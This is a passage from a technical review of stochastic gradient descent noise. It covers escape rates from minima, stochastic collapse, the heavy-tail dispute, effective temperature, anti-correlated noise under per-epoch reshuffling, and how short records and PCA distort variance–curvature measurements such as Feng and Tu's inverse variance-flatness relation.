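Noise that changes with position affects the tails of the parameter's distribution much more than its variance. At ηΓ/h = 0.1, the variance is only 5% above the OU value, but the parameter spends about 80 times as much of its time beyond five standard deviations as it would under the OU model, a difference that a researcher who checks only the variance could miss.

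In one-parameter regression with Gaussian inputs, ηΓ/h equals 2ηh/B, which is tiny for ordinary batch sizes. The effect can be much larger with many parameters, because an error in one direction raises the loss and so increases the noise in all the others. If we drop the smaller term of the regression formula, the average loss in the stationary state is

L_min / (1 − η tr H/(2B))

where L_min is the loss at the minimum. The total curvature tr H now matters, and the average loss becomes infinite when η tr H reaches 2B. With η tr H = 10 and a batch size of 32, the average loss is 1.19 times the minimum, close to the 1.16 that constant noise would give. With a batch size of 8, it is 2.7 times the minimum, compared with 1.6 for constant noise.

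### Escape from a minimum

When the noise is constant and equally strong in all directions, the logarithm of the stationary density is proportional to minus the loss. In the one-parameter model, the logarithm of the noise variance, log D(θ), takes the place of the loss. This changes how quickly SGD can leave a minimum.

*Power-law escape rate of SGD* (Mori, Ziyin and colleagues, 2021) studies the case in which the noise variance is proportional to the loss L, as it roughly is for squared error. The paper introduces a time variable that advances in proportion to L. In this new time, the noise near a minimum is constant, and the parameters move down the gradient of log L instead of L. The usual escape formula then applies, with the barrier measured in log L.

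In one dimension, with a noise variance of 2Lh/B, the escape rate is approximately proportional to

(L_barrier/L_min)^(−B/(ηh))

where h is the curvature at the minimum. The full exponent that Mori and colleagues derive also depends on the number of steep directions. Under constant noise, the escape rate depends on the difference between the two losses, but here it depends on their ratio. A minimum with a loss of zero is impossible to leave. The exponent is smaller at sharper minima, so SGD leaves them sooner than flat minima with the same two losses.

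Batch size strongly affects this factor. For a barrier with twice the loss of the minimum and a batch size of 8, the formula gives a factor of 1/65,536 at ηh = 0.5 and 1/256 at ηh = 1. With a batch size of 128, the factor at ηh = 1 is 2⁻¹²⁸, so SGD would effectively never cross such a barrier. This kind of escape can matter for small batches or very low barriers, but it probably doesn't explain how large-batch training finds flat minima.

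### Circulating currents

With more than one parameter, the stationary density no longer fully describes the dynamics. The parameters can keep circulating while their distribution stays the same, as water can in a full basin.

An OU process already shows this. In the plane of two Hessian eigenvectors with curvatures h₁ and h₂, the line from the minimum to the parameters sweeps out an average signed area of

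ηC₁₂(h₁ − h₂) / (2(h₁ + h₂))

per unit of time. The circulation stops if the noise in the two directions is uncorrelated or the curvatures are equal. More generally, an OU process has no currents exactly when H and C have the same eigenvectors. The small correlations that Zhang and colleagues measured therefore suggest that circulation in any one plane is slow compared with the random motion.

Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, use the swept area to measure circulation in SGD. Random motion adds positive and negative area that cancels on average, but a current adds area in proportion to the length of the record. They also define an entropy production σ for each path, which is positive on average when currents are present. Theory predicts that paths with entropy production −σ are e^(−σ) times as likely as paths with +σ. They confirmed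 this relation in a small regression network and a handwritten-digit classifier.

The noise also changes where the parameters spend their time. Chaudhari and Soatto write the stationary density as exp(−Φ/T), where T is proportional to the learning rate and the potential Φ depends on both the loss and the noise covariance. The most likely parameters are at the minima of Φ, which need not be minima of the loss. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) point out that an explicit formula for Φ is known only in special cases, such as linear regression. This makes the potential hard to test in a deep network.

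Any oscillating mass, including one in thermal equilibrium, traces clockwise loops in a plot of position and velocity. The loops that Kunin and colleagues found in such plots are therefore not evidence of these currents.

### Attraction to places without noise

Setting d = 0 in the one-parameter model removes the noise at θ = 0. Position and noise then shrink together, and the logarithm of the distance follows a random walk with drift:

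d log|θ| = −(h + ηΓ/2) dt + √(ηΓ) dW

The term ηΓ/2 pulls the parameter towards zero even when h = 0. It also outweighs negative curvature when h is above −ηΓ/2, so SGD can settle at a maximum of the loss.

A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose we multiply a number at each step by either 1.6 or 0.5, with equal probability. Its average grows by 5% per step, or about 130-fold over 100 steps. But a typical sequence contains 50 multiplications of each kind, which reduce the number to about 0.00001 of its initial value. A few extremely large outcomes account for the growth of the average.

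*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) identifies places in the parameter space of neural networks where this can happen. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, the gradient for these weights is zero on every batch, so the neuron stays switched off. Two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. In both cases, the network is equivalent to a simpler one, and SGD can't escape once it reaches that state exactly. Noise can also attract SGD towards these places from nearby, by the same mechanism as in the one-parameter model.

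To look for such collapse, they trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. After training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Batch size had no such simple effect, although the theory predicts that smaller batches should increase the attraction as higher learning rates do. The experiments therefore show that the networks become simpler, but they are weaker evidence that gradient noise is the cause.

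In a further experiment, networks trained at a learning rate of 0.1 for different lengths of time before the rate was lowered to 0.01. The training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps, but waiting longer before lowering the rate still improved the final test accuracy and reduced the number of independent neurons.

The paper explains the benefit with a two-layer linear network, which learns its target as a set of separate modes. A mode of strength s that starts near zero typically grows at a rate of 2s − ηζ², where η is the learning rate and ζ measures the noise. Modes with s below ηζ²/2 shrink instead. These weak modes often consist mainly of noise in the training data, so suppressing them improves predictions on new data. They can grow again after the learning rate falls, but the longer the high rate lasted, the closer to zero they start.

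Attraction to low-noise regions can also prevent useful learning. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs a loss surface on which SGD escapes a saddle point arbitrarily slowly, whatever the learning rate.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, followed the noise while such networks were learning. For a network with m layers, the noise variance in the learned amplitude w of a mode is proportional to

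[2(s − w)² + q²] w^(4(m−1)/m)

where q² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The formula assumes that the modes don't mix and that the layers stay balanced in size. The noise is small at the start, when w is near zero. Without label noise, it peaks when a two-layer network has learned half of the mode, or a four-layer network 60%, and vanishes when the mode is complete. In simulations, the noise along each mode peaked before the network had fully learned it, even though the two assumptions held only approximately. A peak in the noise can therefore show which mode a network is currently learning.

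SGD learned the modes more slowly than full-gradient descent but in the same order, from strongest to weakest. This agrees with the growth rate 2s − ηζ², under which moderate noise delays a mode and only strong noise suppresses it. At the end of training, the amplitude's distribution was concentrated at a single value when the labels were exact. With noisy labels it was approximately Gaussian, as in an OU process.

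### The dispute over heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban proposed that gradient noise has heavy tails and follows a stable distribution with infinite variance. Such distributions are the limits of sums of many independent terms with infinite variance, just as the Gaussian is the limit when the variance is finite. Such noise would make SGD jump, and according to Huang and Deng, the time it takes to leave a minimum would then depend mainly on the width of the surrounding basin, not its depth.

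*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) objects that the variance of gradient noise is finite. The variance is certainly finite for a finite dataset, because there are only finitely many gradients at any θ. But a stable distribution could still approximate the noise well over the range of values that occur in training, so the objection is not decisive.

The effect of batch size is a better test. Averaging independent stable variables changes their scale but leaves the tails equally heavy, whereas averages of variables with finite variance become more Gaussian as the batch grows. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* tested the noise of individual parameters in AlexNet and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The share of parameters that passed a test for Gaussian noise rose with batch size. In one AlexNet layer,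 almost no parameters passed at the smallest batch sizes, while in ResNet-56 more than 85% passed at every batch size. These percentages are somewhat too high, because the test also passed parameters whose gradient was always zero. Panigrahi and colleagues had found in 2019 that the noise looked Gaussian at batch sizes above 500.

A second explanation is that the parameters can have heavy tails even when the noise doesn't. The one-parameter model above has power-law tails, although its noise is Gaussian at every position. Hodgkinson and Mahoney argued in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2021) that noise whose size depends on the parameters can produce such tails. Gurbuzbalaban, Simsekli and Zhu proved in *The heavy-tail phenomenon in SGD* (2021) that even linear regression on well-behaved data can produce parameters with infinite variance. Two of the three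 had earlier proposed the stable noise, but this result doesn't require it.

Language data provide a third possible cause. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the k-th most common word appears about 1/k as often as the most common one. If a token occurs in one batch out of 500, the gradient of its input embedding is zero in the other 499. The gradient's kurtosis (a measure of how extreme the largest values are) is then at least about 500, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. This happens even when the parameters are fixed and the variance is finite.

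Huang and Deng attribute the heavy-tailed gradients of language models to Zipf's law and cite Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues (2024), *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. The main finding of that paper, however, is that SGD learns rare words slowly, and these words together make up much of the data. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that gradient descent performs worse as the vocabulary grows, and that this scaling is worst when word frequencies follow Zipf's law. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) uses word frequencies as motivation but adds artificial heavy-tailed noise in its synthetic experiments. None of these results shows how much of the noise in a large language model comes from rare tokens.

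Freezing the parameters and varying the batch size would separate the three explanations for the heavy tails. If the tails come from noise that changes with position, they should disappear when the parameters are frozen. If they come from rare tokens, they should remain but get lighter as the batch grows. If the noise is stable, the tails would be the same at every batch size. For image classifiers, the evidence is against stable noise. Xie and colleagues found almost no power-law noise in a frozen LeNet, and larger batches made the noise more Gaussian in AlexNet and ResNet.

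### How far a single temperature goes

Despite all these complications, a single effective temperature may still describe some properties of training. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues tested this idea using free energy, a quantity that physical systems at constant temperature minimize:

F = U − TS

Here U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the parameter distribution (a measure of how widely the parameters spread), and T is the temperature. They hypothesize that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimizes F, and that T rises with the learning rate.

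They trained scale-invariant networks, whose output depends only on the direction of the weight vector and not on its length. They kept this length fixed, which prevented the effective step size from changing during training. They drew batches independently, trained for 1.6 million steps and estimated the entropy from the distances between recorded weight vectors. They set the temperature at each learning rate to the slope dU/dS. This makes F stationary there by construction, so the test was whether one consistent temperature existed over a wide range of learning rates and rose steadily with the rate.

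For the small network, which couldn't fit all the training images, it did. But an OU process passes the same test with any constant noise covariance. Its excess loss is (η/4) tr C, and its entropy grows by ½ log η per parameter, so the slope dU/dS is

T = η tr C / (2 × number of parameters)

This temperature rises with the learning rate even when the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. So the result supports using a single number to describe the balance between loss and total spread, but it doesn't show that the density depends only on the loss.

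For the large network, the temperature behaved similarly at moderate learning rates. At low rates, the network kept approaching a perfect fit, and the temperature fell steadily towards zero during training. A constant temperature fails here because tr C falls with the loss and, by the OU formula, the temperature falls with tr C.

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues extended the approach to weight decay, again for scale-invariant networks. In such a network, the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so each gradient step makes the vector longer, while weight decay shortens it. If n is the number of parameters and σ² is the noise variance per direction at unit length, the length r settles where the two effects balance:

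r⁴ = ησ²(n − 1)/(2λ)

They treat the weight decay λ as a pressure p and r²/2 as a volume V. With a suitable temperature, the balance becomes the ideal gas law, pV = RT, where R = (n − 1)/2. Their full theory assumes equally strong noise in all directions perpendicular to the weight vector, but the formula for r requires only that the total noise be constant.

They tested the theory on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Using the measured σ², the formula predicted r well except when both settings were large. The theory also predicts how the entropy should respond to the two settings:

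∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (n − 1)/2

After smoothing, the measurements agreed with this relation to within about 3%.

This agreement is weaker evidence for a temperature than it seems, because the relation follows from scale invariance alone. If we multiply the weights by a, the learning rate by a² and the weight decay by 1/a², every SGD step is the same but a times as large. The entropy then rises by (n − 1) log a, which gives exactly the relation above for any kind of noise. The test therefore confirms that the runs had settled and the entropy estimates were consistent.

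The theory also predicts that SGD minimizes the free energy and that the entropy stays constant along certain combinations of settings, but both predictions require the potential Φ and so remain untested in real networks. The noise variance σ² also changed with the settings, mainly with the product ηλ, although the theory treats it as constant. At a weight decay of 0.1, the temperature even fell as the learning rate rose from 0.1 to about 0.3. A single temperature can thus summarize the total noise at given settings, but that temperature depends on more than the learning rate and weight decay.

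## Finite datasets and noise that cancels within an epoch

Both baselines assume that the noise is independent from step to step. This holds if SGD draws each batch from the whole dataset, regardless of earlier draws. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes reshuffling the dataset every epoch as much more common in deep learning. Reshuffling breaks the assumption because an example that has appeared in one batch cannot appear in another batch of the same epoch.

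### Why the noise cancels

Suppose the parameters stay at a fixed θ for a whole epoch. The M batch gradients together use every example exactly once, so their average is the full gradient and the M noise terms add to zero. In the two-parameter valley, the noise in x is −1 for two of the four examples and +1 for the other two, so an epoch that begins with the two −1 examples must end with the two +1 examples.

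Let c be the variance of the noise in one direction (again, not the diffusion exponent), and let ρ be the correlation between two batches of the same epoch. The sum of all M noise terms has variance Mc + M(M − 1)ρc. This must be zero, so ρ = −1/(M − 1). If we pick a step at random, the step D places later belongs to the same epoch with probability (M − D)/M. Multiplying the two gives the autocorrelation formula that Kühn and Rosenow derive from the sampling probabilities:

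cov(δgₖ, δgₖ₊D) = −C (M − D)/(M(M − 1)) for 1 ≤ D ≤ M

Steps more than an epoch apart are uncorrelated.

With 1,000 batches per epoch, the correlation between neighbouring steps is only −0.001. But one step's correlations with all the others add up to −1, which exactly offsets the step's own variance, so the noise doesn't accumulate from one epoch to the next.

### A bridge instead of a walk

Consider SGD without momentum in a direction so flat that the pull is negligible over an epoch. After j steps of the epoch, the displacement caused by noise has variance

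η²c j(M − j)/(M − 1)

This grows at first like the variance of a free walk, peaks at about η²cM/4 halfway through the epoch, and returns to zero at the end. Mathematicians call a random path with fixed endpoints a bridge. Averaged over all the steps of the epoch, its variance is about

η²cM/6

Each new shuffle starts a new bridge from the same point. The expected squared displacement over D steps is therefore about

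(η²cM/3) [1 − (1 − D/M)³]

up to D = M, and it stays at η²cM/3 for longer intervals. An OU process with a relaxation time of M/3 steps would give a similar curve, although here nothing pulls the parameters back. A displacement that levels off after about an epoch is therefore weak evidence of a pull.

Ignashin and colleagues assume independent batches and predict that the variance along a nearly flat direction keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps. If each epoch instead uses every example exactly once, the variance stops growing after the first epoch, as long as the noise doesn't change with position.

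The cancellation also weakens the OU explanation for the late diffusion exponent of 0.78 that Chen, Qu and Gong measured in ResNet-14. Their epochs had about 49 steps, and they fitted the exponent in windows of 1,000 steps. If they reshuffled in the usual way, constant noise would add almost nothing to the squared displacement beyond 49 steps. Any further growth would have to come from slow drift or from noise that changes with position.

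In steeper directions, the pull limits the spread before the end of the epoch does. The OU variance ηc/(2h) equals the bridge variance η²cM/6 at the curvature

h_cross = 3/(ηM)

where the relaxation time is a third of an epoch. Kühn and Rosenow's exact variance also covers the transition. Without momentum and for small steps, it reduces to

σ² = ηc/(2h) × [1 − 2(a − 1 + e⁻ᵃ)/a²]

where a = ηhM is the number of relaxation times in an epoch.

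| Relaxation time (epochs) | Variance relative to the OU value |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 1/3 | 54% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 10 | 3.3% |

If the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, an OU process spreads equally in all directions. When the noise cancels within each epoch, this is still true for curvatures well above h_cross. Below h_cross, the variance is proportional to c and therefore to h, so the parameters spread least along the flattest directions.

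In the two-parameter valley with η = 0.1 and M = 4, h_cross is 7.5, and the curvatures along both x and y are below it. Independent draws give a variance of about 0.05 in both directions. Reshuffling reduces the variance to 0.0083 along x, a factor of about 6, and to 0.000083 along y, a factor of about 600. The cancellation is exact here because all four examples have the same curvatures, which makes the noise independent of position.

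If training shuffles the examples only once and repeats that order, the parameters trace the same loop in every epoch. Along a flat direction, their variance around the centre of the loop is on average η²cM/12, half the value when the examples are reshuffled every epoch.

Momentum multiplies the bridge variance by 1/(1 − β)², provided the epoch is much longer than 1/(1 − β) steps. The OU variance rises only by 1/(1 − β), so the crossover moves to

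h_cross = 3(1 − β)/(ηM)

### The test on LeNet

Kühn and Rosenow tested the theory on a LeNet with about 137,000 parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with momentum 0.9 and a batch size of 50, so M = 1,000. The learning rate fell by 2% per epoch, from 0.005 to about 0.0007. By the end, the network classified every training image and 63% of the test images correctly. They then trained for another 20 epochs at a constant learning rate and recorded the weights and the noise along the eigenvectors of the 5,000 largest Hessian eigenvalues. They did not use principal components, because these distort the variances in a record of this length.

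To measure the noise directly, they computed the full gradient at each of the 20,000 steps. With that many steps, the correlation in a single direction can be measured only to within about 0.007, which is seven times the predicted effect. When averaged over the 5,000 directions, the measured correlations closely followed the formula.

Their settings put the crossover at 3 × 0.1/(0.0007 × 1,000) ≈ 0.43, and only about 35 eigenvalues were larger. The variance of the weights was roughly the same in all of those directions, as in the OU model with noise proportional to the Hessian. After they subtracted the mean velocity of the weights, the variance in the thousands of flatter directions grew as the curvature to the power 1.077 ± 0.012, close to the predicted power of 1. The variance of single steps grew as the curvature to the power 1.066, so most of the discrepancy probably comes from noise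 that isn't exactly proportional to the Hessian.

They also compared the two variances. Twice the variance of the position divided by the variance of a single step is a number of steps, which they call the correlation time. Without momentum, it equals the relaxation time of an OU process. In flat directions, the theory predicts

(M/3) × (1 + β)/(1 − β)

or about 6,300 steps for this LeNet, and the measurements agreed reasonably well. This prediction doesn't require the noise to be proportional to the Hessian. It also isn't the time over which the parameters forget their position. Momentum raises the ratio by a factor of 19 because it widens the spread of positions much more than that of single steps, but each bridge still closes after about 1,000 steps.

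A correlation time of 6,300 steps is almost a third of the record, so the short record alone might have produced the ceiling. As a control, Kühn and Rosenow repeated the 20 epochs with every batch drawn from the whole dataset. (The appendix describes this as sampling with replacement, but the main text says "without replacement", apparently by mistake.) The anti-correlations disappeared, and the region of equal spread extended to much flatter directions. The variance still fell in the flattest directions, where the correlation time reached a ceiling about ten times as high as before.

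This second ceiling comes from the length of the record. Subtracting the mean velocity from a free walk of T steps leaves an average variance of η²cT/12 around its mean. The bridge variance is η²cM/6. Momentum multiplies both variances by the same factor, so the ratio of the first to the second remains T/(2M). With T = 20M, this ratio is ten, which matches the measured value.

Kühn and Rosenow also varied the learning rate, momentum and batch size, with five random seeds for each setting. The crossover and the correlation time followed the theory well, though the deviations were larger than the differences between seeds. The theory also worked when the batch size didn't divide the dataset evenly. For ResNet-20, a deeper network with about 272,000 parameters, they examined the 400 largest eigenvalues and report good agreement, but the weight variance grew with a power of 0.82 ± 0.10, which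 is further from 1 than in LeNet.

The smaller spread lowers the predicted loss. Kühn and Rosenow sum the excess loss ½hσ² over the 5,000 directions and get a total 62% below the value for equal spread. They calculate this from the measured eigenvalues and the predicted variances, and including the remaining 132,000 directions would make the difference larger. The smaller spread also affects the test of stationarity that compares the excess loss with the kinetic energy of the parameters. Reshuffling leaves the variance of single steps almost unchanged, so a fully settled network could fail that test by a wide margin.

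Flat directions also affect what the network computes. When Kühn and Rosenow removed the part of the weight vector along the 35 steepest eigenvectors, test accuracy fell only from 63% to 54%. It fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, after they removed about 7,000 directions. They suggest that the reduced spread in flat directions makes a minimum more stable, but they did not test this.

Experiments with artificial noise suggest that anti-correlation can affect the solution. Orvieto and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, added random perturbations to full-gradient descent and found that anti-correlated consecutive perturbations led to wider minima and better results on new data than independent ones. However, their noise cancels between neighbouring steps, whereas reshuffling spreads the cancellation over an epoch, so the benefit may not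 carry over.

### What remains at the end of an epoch

The cancellation is exact only if the weights stay still. In a direction with some curvature, the pull toward the minimum has more time to shrink the effect of early noise than of late noise, so some noise remains at the end of the epoch. When the relaxation time is longer than an epoch, the variance at the ends of epochs is about a²/12 of the OU value, where a is the epoch length divided by the relaxation time. For a relaxation time of ten epochs this is 0.08%, compared with 3.3% when averaged over all steps. Estimates of the parameters' spread that use only end-of-epoch checkpoints can therefore be far too low.

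The small error at the end of an epoch helps optimization. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, the error after T single-example steps is of order 1/T with independent draws and N/T² with reshuffling. Ignoring constant factors, reshuffling therefore gives a hundredth of the error after 100 epochs. For SGD with a constant learning rate η, *Random Reshuffling for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) similarly reports that reshuffling reduces the long-run error from order Mη to order (Mη)².

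Momentum also leaves some noise uncancelled. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, isolates this effect by running the same batches in different orders. For small η, plain SGD gives every gradient the same weight, so the order changes the endpoint only by an amount of order η². With momentum, the latest gradients have not had their full effect when the run stops. For β = 0.9 and a window of 16 steps, the first gradient has had 81.5% of its total effect by the end, but the last has had only 10%. Because of this unequal weighting, the order changes the endpoint by an amount proportional to η.

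The variance between data orders should therefore grow as η⁴ for plain SGD and as η² for SGD with momentum. Sweeney started each replay from the same saved state and measured exponents of 4.00 for plain SGD, 2.00 for SGD with momentum, and 1.83 for AdamW.

This remainder is small when the epoch is long. With β = 0.9 and M = 1,000, the undelivered pushes have about 2.5% of the average bridge variance, and they arrive early in the next epoch, so they don't accumulate. Data order can matter more when training is short. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles of each. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the standard deviation of held-out loss across shuffles was 0.0042, over three times the average difference between the mixtures. With one shuffle per mixture, the comparison changed sign in 44% of cases.

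### Directions without noise

A finite dataset multiplies the noise covariance of each step by 1 − B/N, which equals 1 − 1/M, so the reduction depends only on M, the number of batches per epoch. For Kühn and Rosenow's LeNet, it lowers the variance by 0.1%, which is negligible compared with the effect of the anti-correlations in flat directions. With ten batches per epoch it lowers the variance by 10%, and with two it lowers it by half. *On the Batch Size Selection in Stochastic Gradient Methods Using No-Replacement Sampling* (2025) uses this reduction in a rule for choosing the batch size.

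*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), which studies the curvature at which SGD becomes unstable, writes the factor as (N − B)/(N − 1). The two forms agree once we account for different definitions of the single-example covariance. The paper argues that sampling without replacement doesn't shift the stability limit appreciably in practice. This is consistent with the bridge argument, since the steepest directions usually relax long before the end of an epoch.

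The number of examples also limits the number of directions that contain noise. The matrix C(θ) is proportional to a sum of N terms, one for each example's deviation from the full gradient. Each term has rank 1, and the deviations add up to zero, so the rank of C(θ) is at most N − 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a LeNet with 137,000 parameters has at least 87,000 independent directions without gradient noise at a given θ. If every epoch uses the same batches, the noise at fixed θ spans at most M − 1 directions, or 999 in this case.

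Along a noiseless direction, an OU process with constant C has no stationary spread, and a free walk doesn't move. Mandt and colleagues' exact posterior sampler is impossible whenever the network has at least as many parameters as training examples, because it needs the inverse of C, which then doesn't exist. The noiseless directions can change as θ moves in a neural network, but they are permanent in linear regression. There, every gradient is a linear combination of the input vectors, so SGD never moves the weights perpendicular to all the inputs.

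*Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (2021) shows that the noise has low rank in networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data. It contrasts this with the common toy model that adds random perturbations to exact gradients.

### Seeing the data once

A language model may train on most of its text only once. Whether the noise cancels then depends on which loss it is measured against. If it is measured against the population loss, which averages over all the text the same source could have produced, every batch is a fresh sample and the noise is independent from step to step, as the baselines assume. If it is measured against the average loss over the dataset, the whole run is one epoch, and the noise at fixed weights sums to zero by the end.

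Both descriptions apply to the same path. At any given θ, the gradients of the two losses differ by a fixed vector with a variance of c/M in each direction, where M is now the number of steps in the whole run. If this difference stays constant, it moves the parameters by a typical distance of η√(cM) over the run, the same as a free walk. This displacement is accumulated noise relative to the population loss, but relative to the dataset's own loss it is drift, and only the bridge around it is noise. The choice of loss makes little difference to the predicted spread in directions that relax in much less time than the run takes.

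The difference between the two losses matters more with repeated passes. In *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement*, Perko (2025) models these passes by replacing the Brownian motion in the SDE with a constant random drift plus one bridge per epoch. During the first pass, the drift and bridge together are ordinary Brownian motion. Later passes repeat the same drift with new bridges if the data are reshuffled, or with the same bridge if the order is fixed.

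Because the drift never changes, it shifts the point where the parameters settle. Perko proves that, for a strongly convex loss and a suitably decreasing learning rate, the model converges to this shifted point. In linear regression, the point has the same mean and covariance as the least-squares estimate from N examples. The theorem concerns the continuous-time model, and Perko argues only heuristically for using that model in place of SGD. Still, it describes how reusing data changes the target of training. The noise in a single pass is independent around the population gradient, but many passes lead to the minimum of the loss on the particular sample.

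## Finite trajectories and what a short record can show

The OU formulas give the spread of positions over an infinitely long run, but a real record covers only T steps. Researchers usually measure the variance of the positions around their average over those steps. If the parameters relax slowly along a direction, this average follows them, and the measured variance is too small.

### The variance inside a window

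Take an OU process that has already reached its stationary distribution, with variance σ² and relaxation time τ. The expected variance inside the window is σ² minus the variance of the window's average. Positions D steps apart have a covariance of σ²e^(−D/τ). Averaging this over all pairs of positions gives the variance of the average:

(2σ²τ/T) [1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))]

Subtracting it from σ² leaves

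σ² [1 − 2τ/T + 2(τ/T)²(1 − e^(−T/τ))]

This approaches σ² slowly, reaching 90% only when the window is about 19 relaxation times long. When T is much shorter than τ, the terms in the brackets almost cancel, and the expected variance is about

σ²T/(3τ)

With a relaxation time of 10,000 steps and a window of 1,500 steps, the approximation gives a measured variance of 5% of the stationary variance, and the exact formula gives 4.8%. Using the measured variance as an estimate of the stationary variance would therefore underestimate it by a factor of about 21.

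Let c again be the variance of the gradient noise in one direction. Substituting ηc/(2h) for σ² and 1/(ηh) for τ turns σ²T/(3τ) into η²cT/6, which is also the variance of a free random walk in the same window. A short record can therefore be used to estimate the noise, but it contains almost no information about the pull.

This can produce a false relationship between variance and curvature. Suppose that the noise is proportional to the curvature, so that the stationary spread is the same in all directions. The short-window variance is then proportional to h, although the true variance doesn't depend on h at all. In the two-parameter valley with η = 0.1 and independent batches, the relaxation times are 10 steps along x and 1,000 along y, and windows of different length would show the following:

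| Window (steps) | Share of true variance, x | Share of true variance, y | Apparent ratio x : y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 3.3% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 26% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 98% | 1.02 |

Noise that cancels within an epoch reduces the true variance by the same function, with the epoch length M in place of T. A single plot of variance against curvature therefore can't distinguish the effect of a short record from that of reshuffling the data.

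### The inverse variance-flatness relation

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Feng and Tu's *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each to classify handwritten digits, using a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.1. Once the loss was changing only slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers at every step for ten epochs (12,000 steps) and applied PCA.

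The weights drifted steadily along the first component and moved like random walkers along the others. Feng and Tu compared the variance along each of these other components with the shape of the loss in that direction. They defined the flatness F as the width of the region in which the loss stays below e (about 2.72) times its value at the centre. The logarithm of the loss was close to quadratic, so the curvature of the loss at the centre is 8L₀/F², where L₀ is the loss there. The measured variance was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴, or to the square of the curvature, so the weights moved least in the flattest directions.

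Feng and Tu call this counter-intuitive because a physical system at constant temperature, with equally strong noise in all directions, spreads furthest where the energy is flattest, with a variance proportional to F². If the noise is instead proportional to the Hessian, the variance doesn't depend on flatness, so a theory has to explain why it scales as F⁻⁴ rather than staying constant.

They found the inverse relation in deeper and convolutional networks, on two image datasets, and with momentum and Adam, and concluded that it is universal. It could still be an artefact of the analysis, because the same method would produce the same artefact in every network.

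Feng and Tu's own explanation also depends on a short record. They model each batch as a spring that pulls the weights towards its own minimum. The relaxation time τ is long because the loss is small, so they consider times much shorter than τ and neglect the displacement of the weights. The weights then follow a free walk whose diffusion constant is smaller in flat directions. This argument concerns the noise and predicts F⁻² instead of F⁻⁴, a discrepancy Feng and Tu attribute to their approximations.

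Kühn and Rosenow identify PCA as another source of error. They simulated SGD with the same curvature and noise strength in every direction, using 2,500 parameters and 12,000 steps to match the size of Feng and Tu's record. The variance was the same along all the original coordinates, but both the variance and the correlation time varied widely across the principal components.

PCA bends a flat spectrum in this way because it finds the directions in which a particular sample happens to vary most and sorts them by variance. Even if the 12,000 positions were independent draws, random matrix theory predicts that the variances of the 2,500 components would range from about 0.3 to 2.1 times the true value. Correlation between positions bends the spectrum much more. For an OU process with a relaxation time of 100 steps, the variance of component 382 would be only about 1% of the first component's.

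The steep spectrum and apparent low dimension in Feng and Tu's data are therefore weak evidence of structure. Between components 20 and 200, the variance fell as a power of rank with exponent −2.6, compared with −2 for a free walk. Excluding the first component, they needed about 35 components to account for 90% of the variance. A free walk needs about 15, so their trajectory was less concentrated than the baseline.

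Kühn and Rosenow's simulation doesn't reproduce the inverse relation, because all of its directions are equally flat. Their second test is relevant to the relation, and used the 450 weights in the first convolutional layer of a LeNet trained without weight decay. They analysed the same ten epochs in two ways. Along the Hessian eigenvectors, with the mean velocity removed, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.02. Along the principal components, the exponent was 1.54. In terms of flatness F, switching from the eigenvectors to the principal components changed the variance's scaling from F⁻² to about F⁻³.

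Linear algebra explains why PCA makes the line steeper. The variances along the principal components are at least as unequal as those along any other set of perpendicular directions. The curvatures along the principal components, which mix steep and flat directions, are no more unequal than those along the Hessian eigenvectors. Using principal components instead of Hessian eigenvectors therefore spreads the variances over a wider range and the curvatures over a narrower one.

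The exponent of 1.02 isn't evidence that the loss surface causes an inverse relation in the long-run spread either. All the curvatures in this layer were below the crossover at which cancellation within an epoch takes over, and in that range the variance follows the noise.

### What support the relation has

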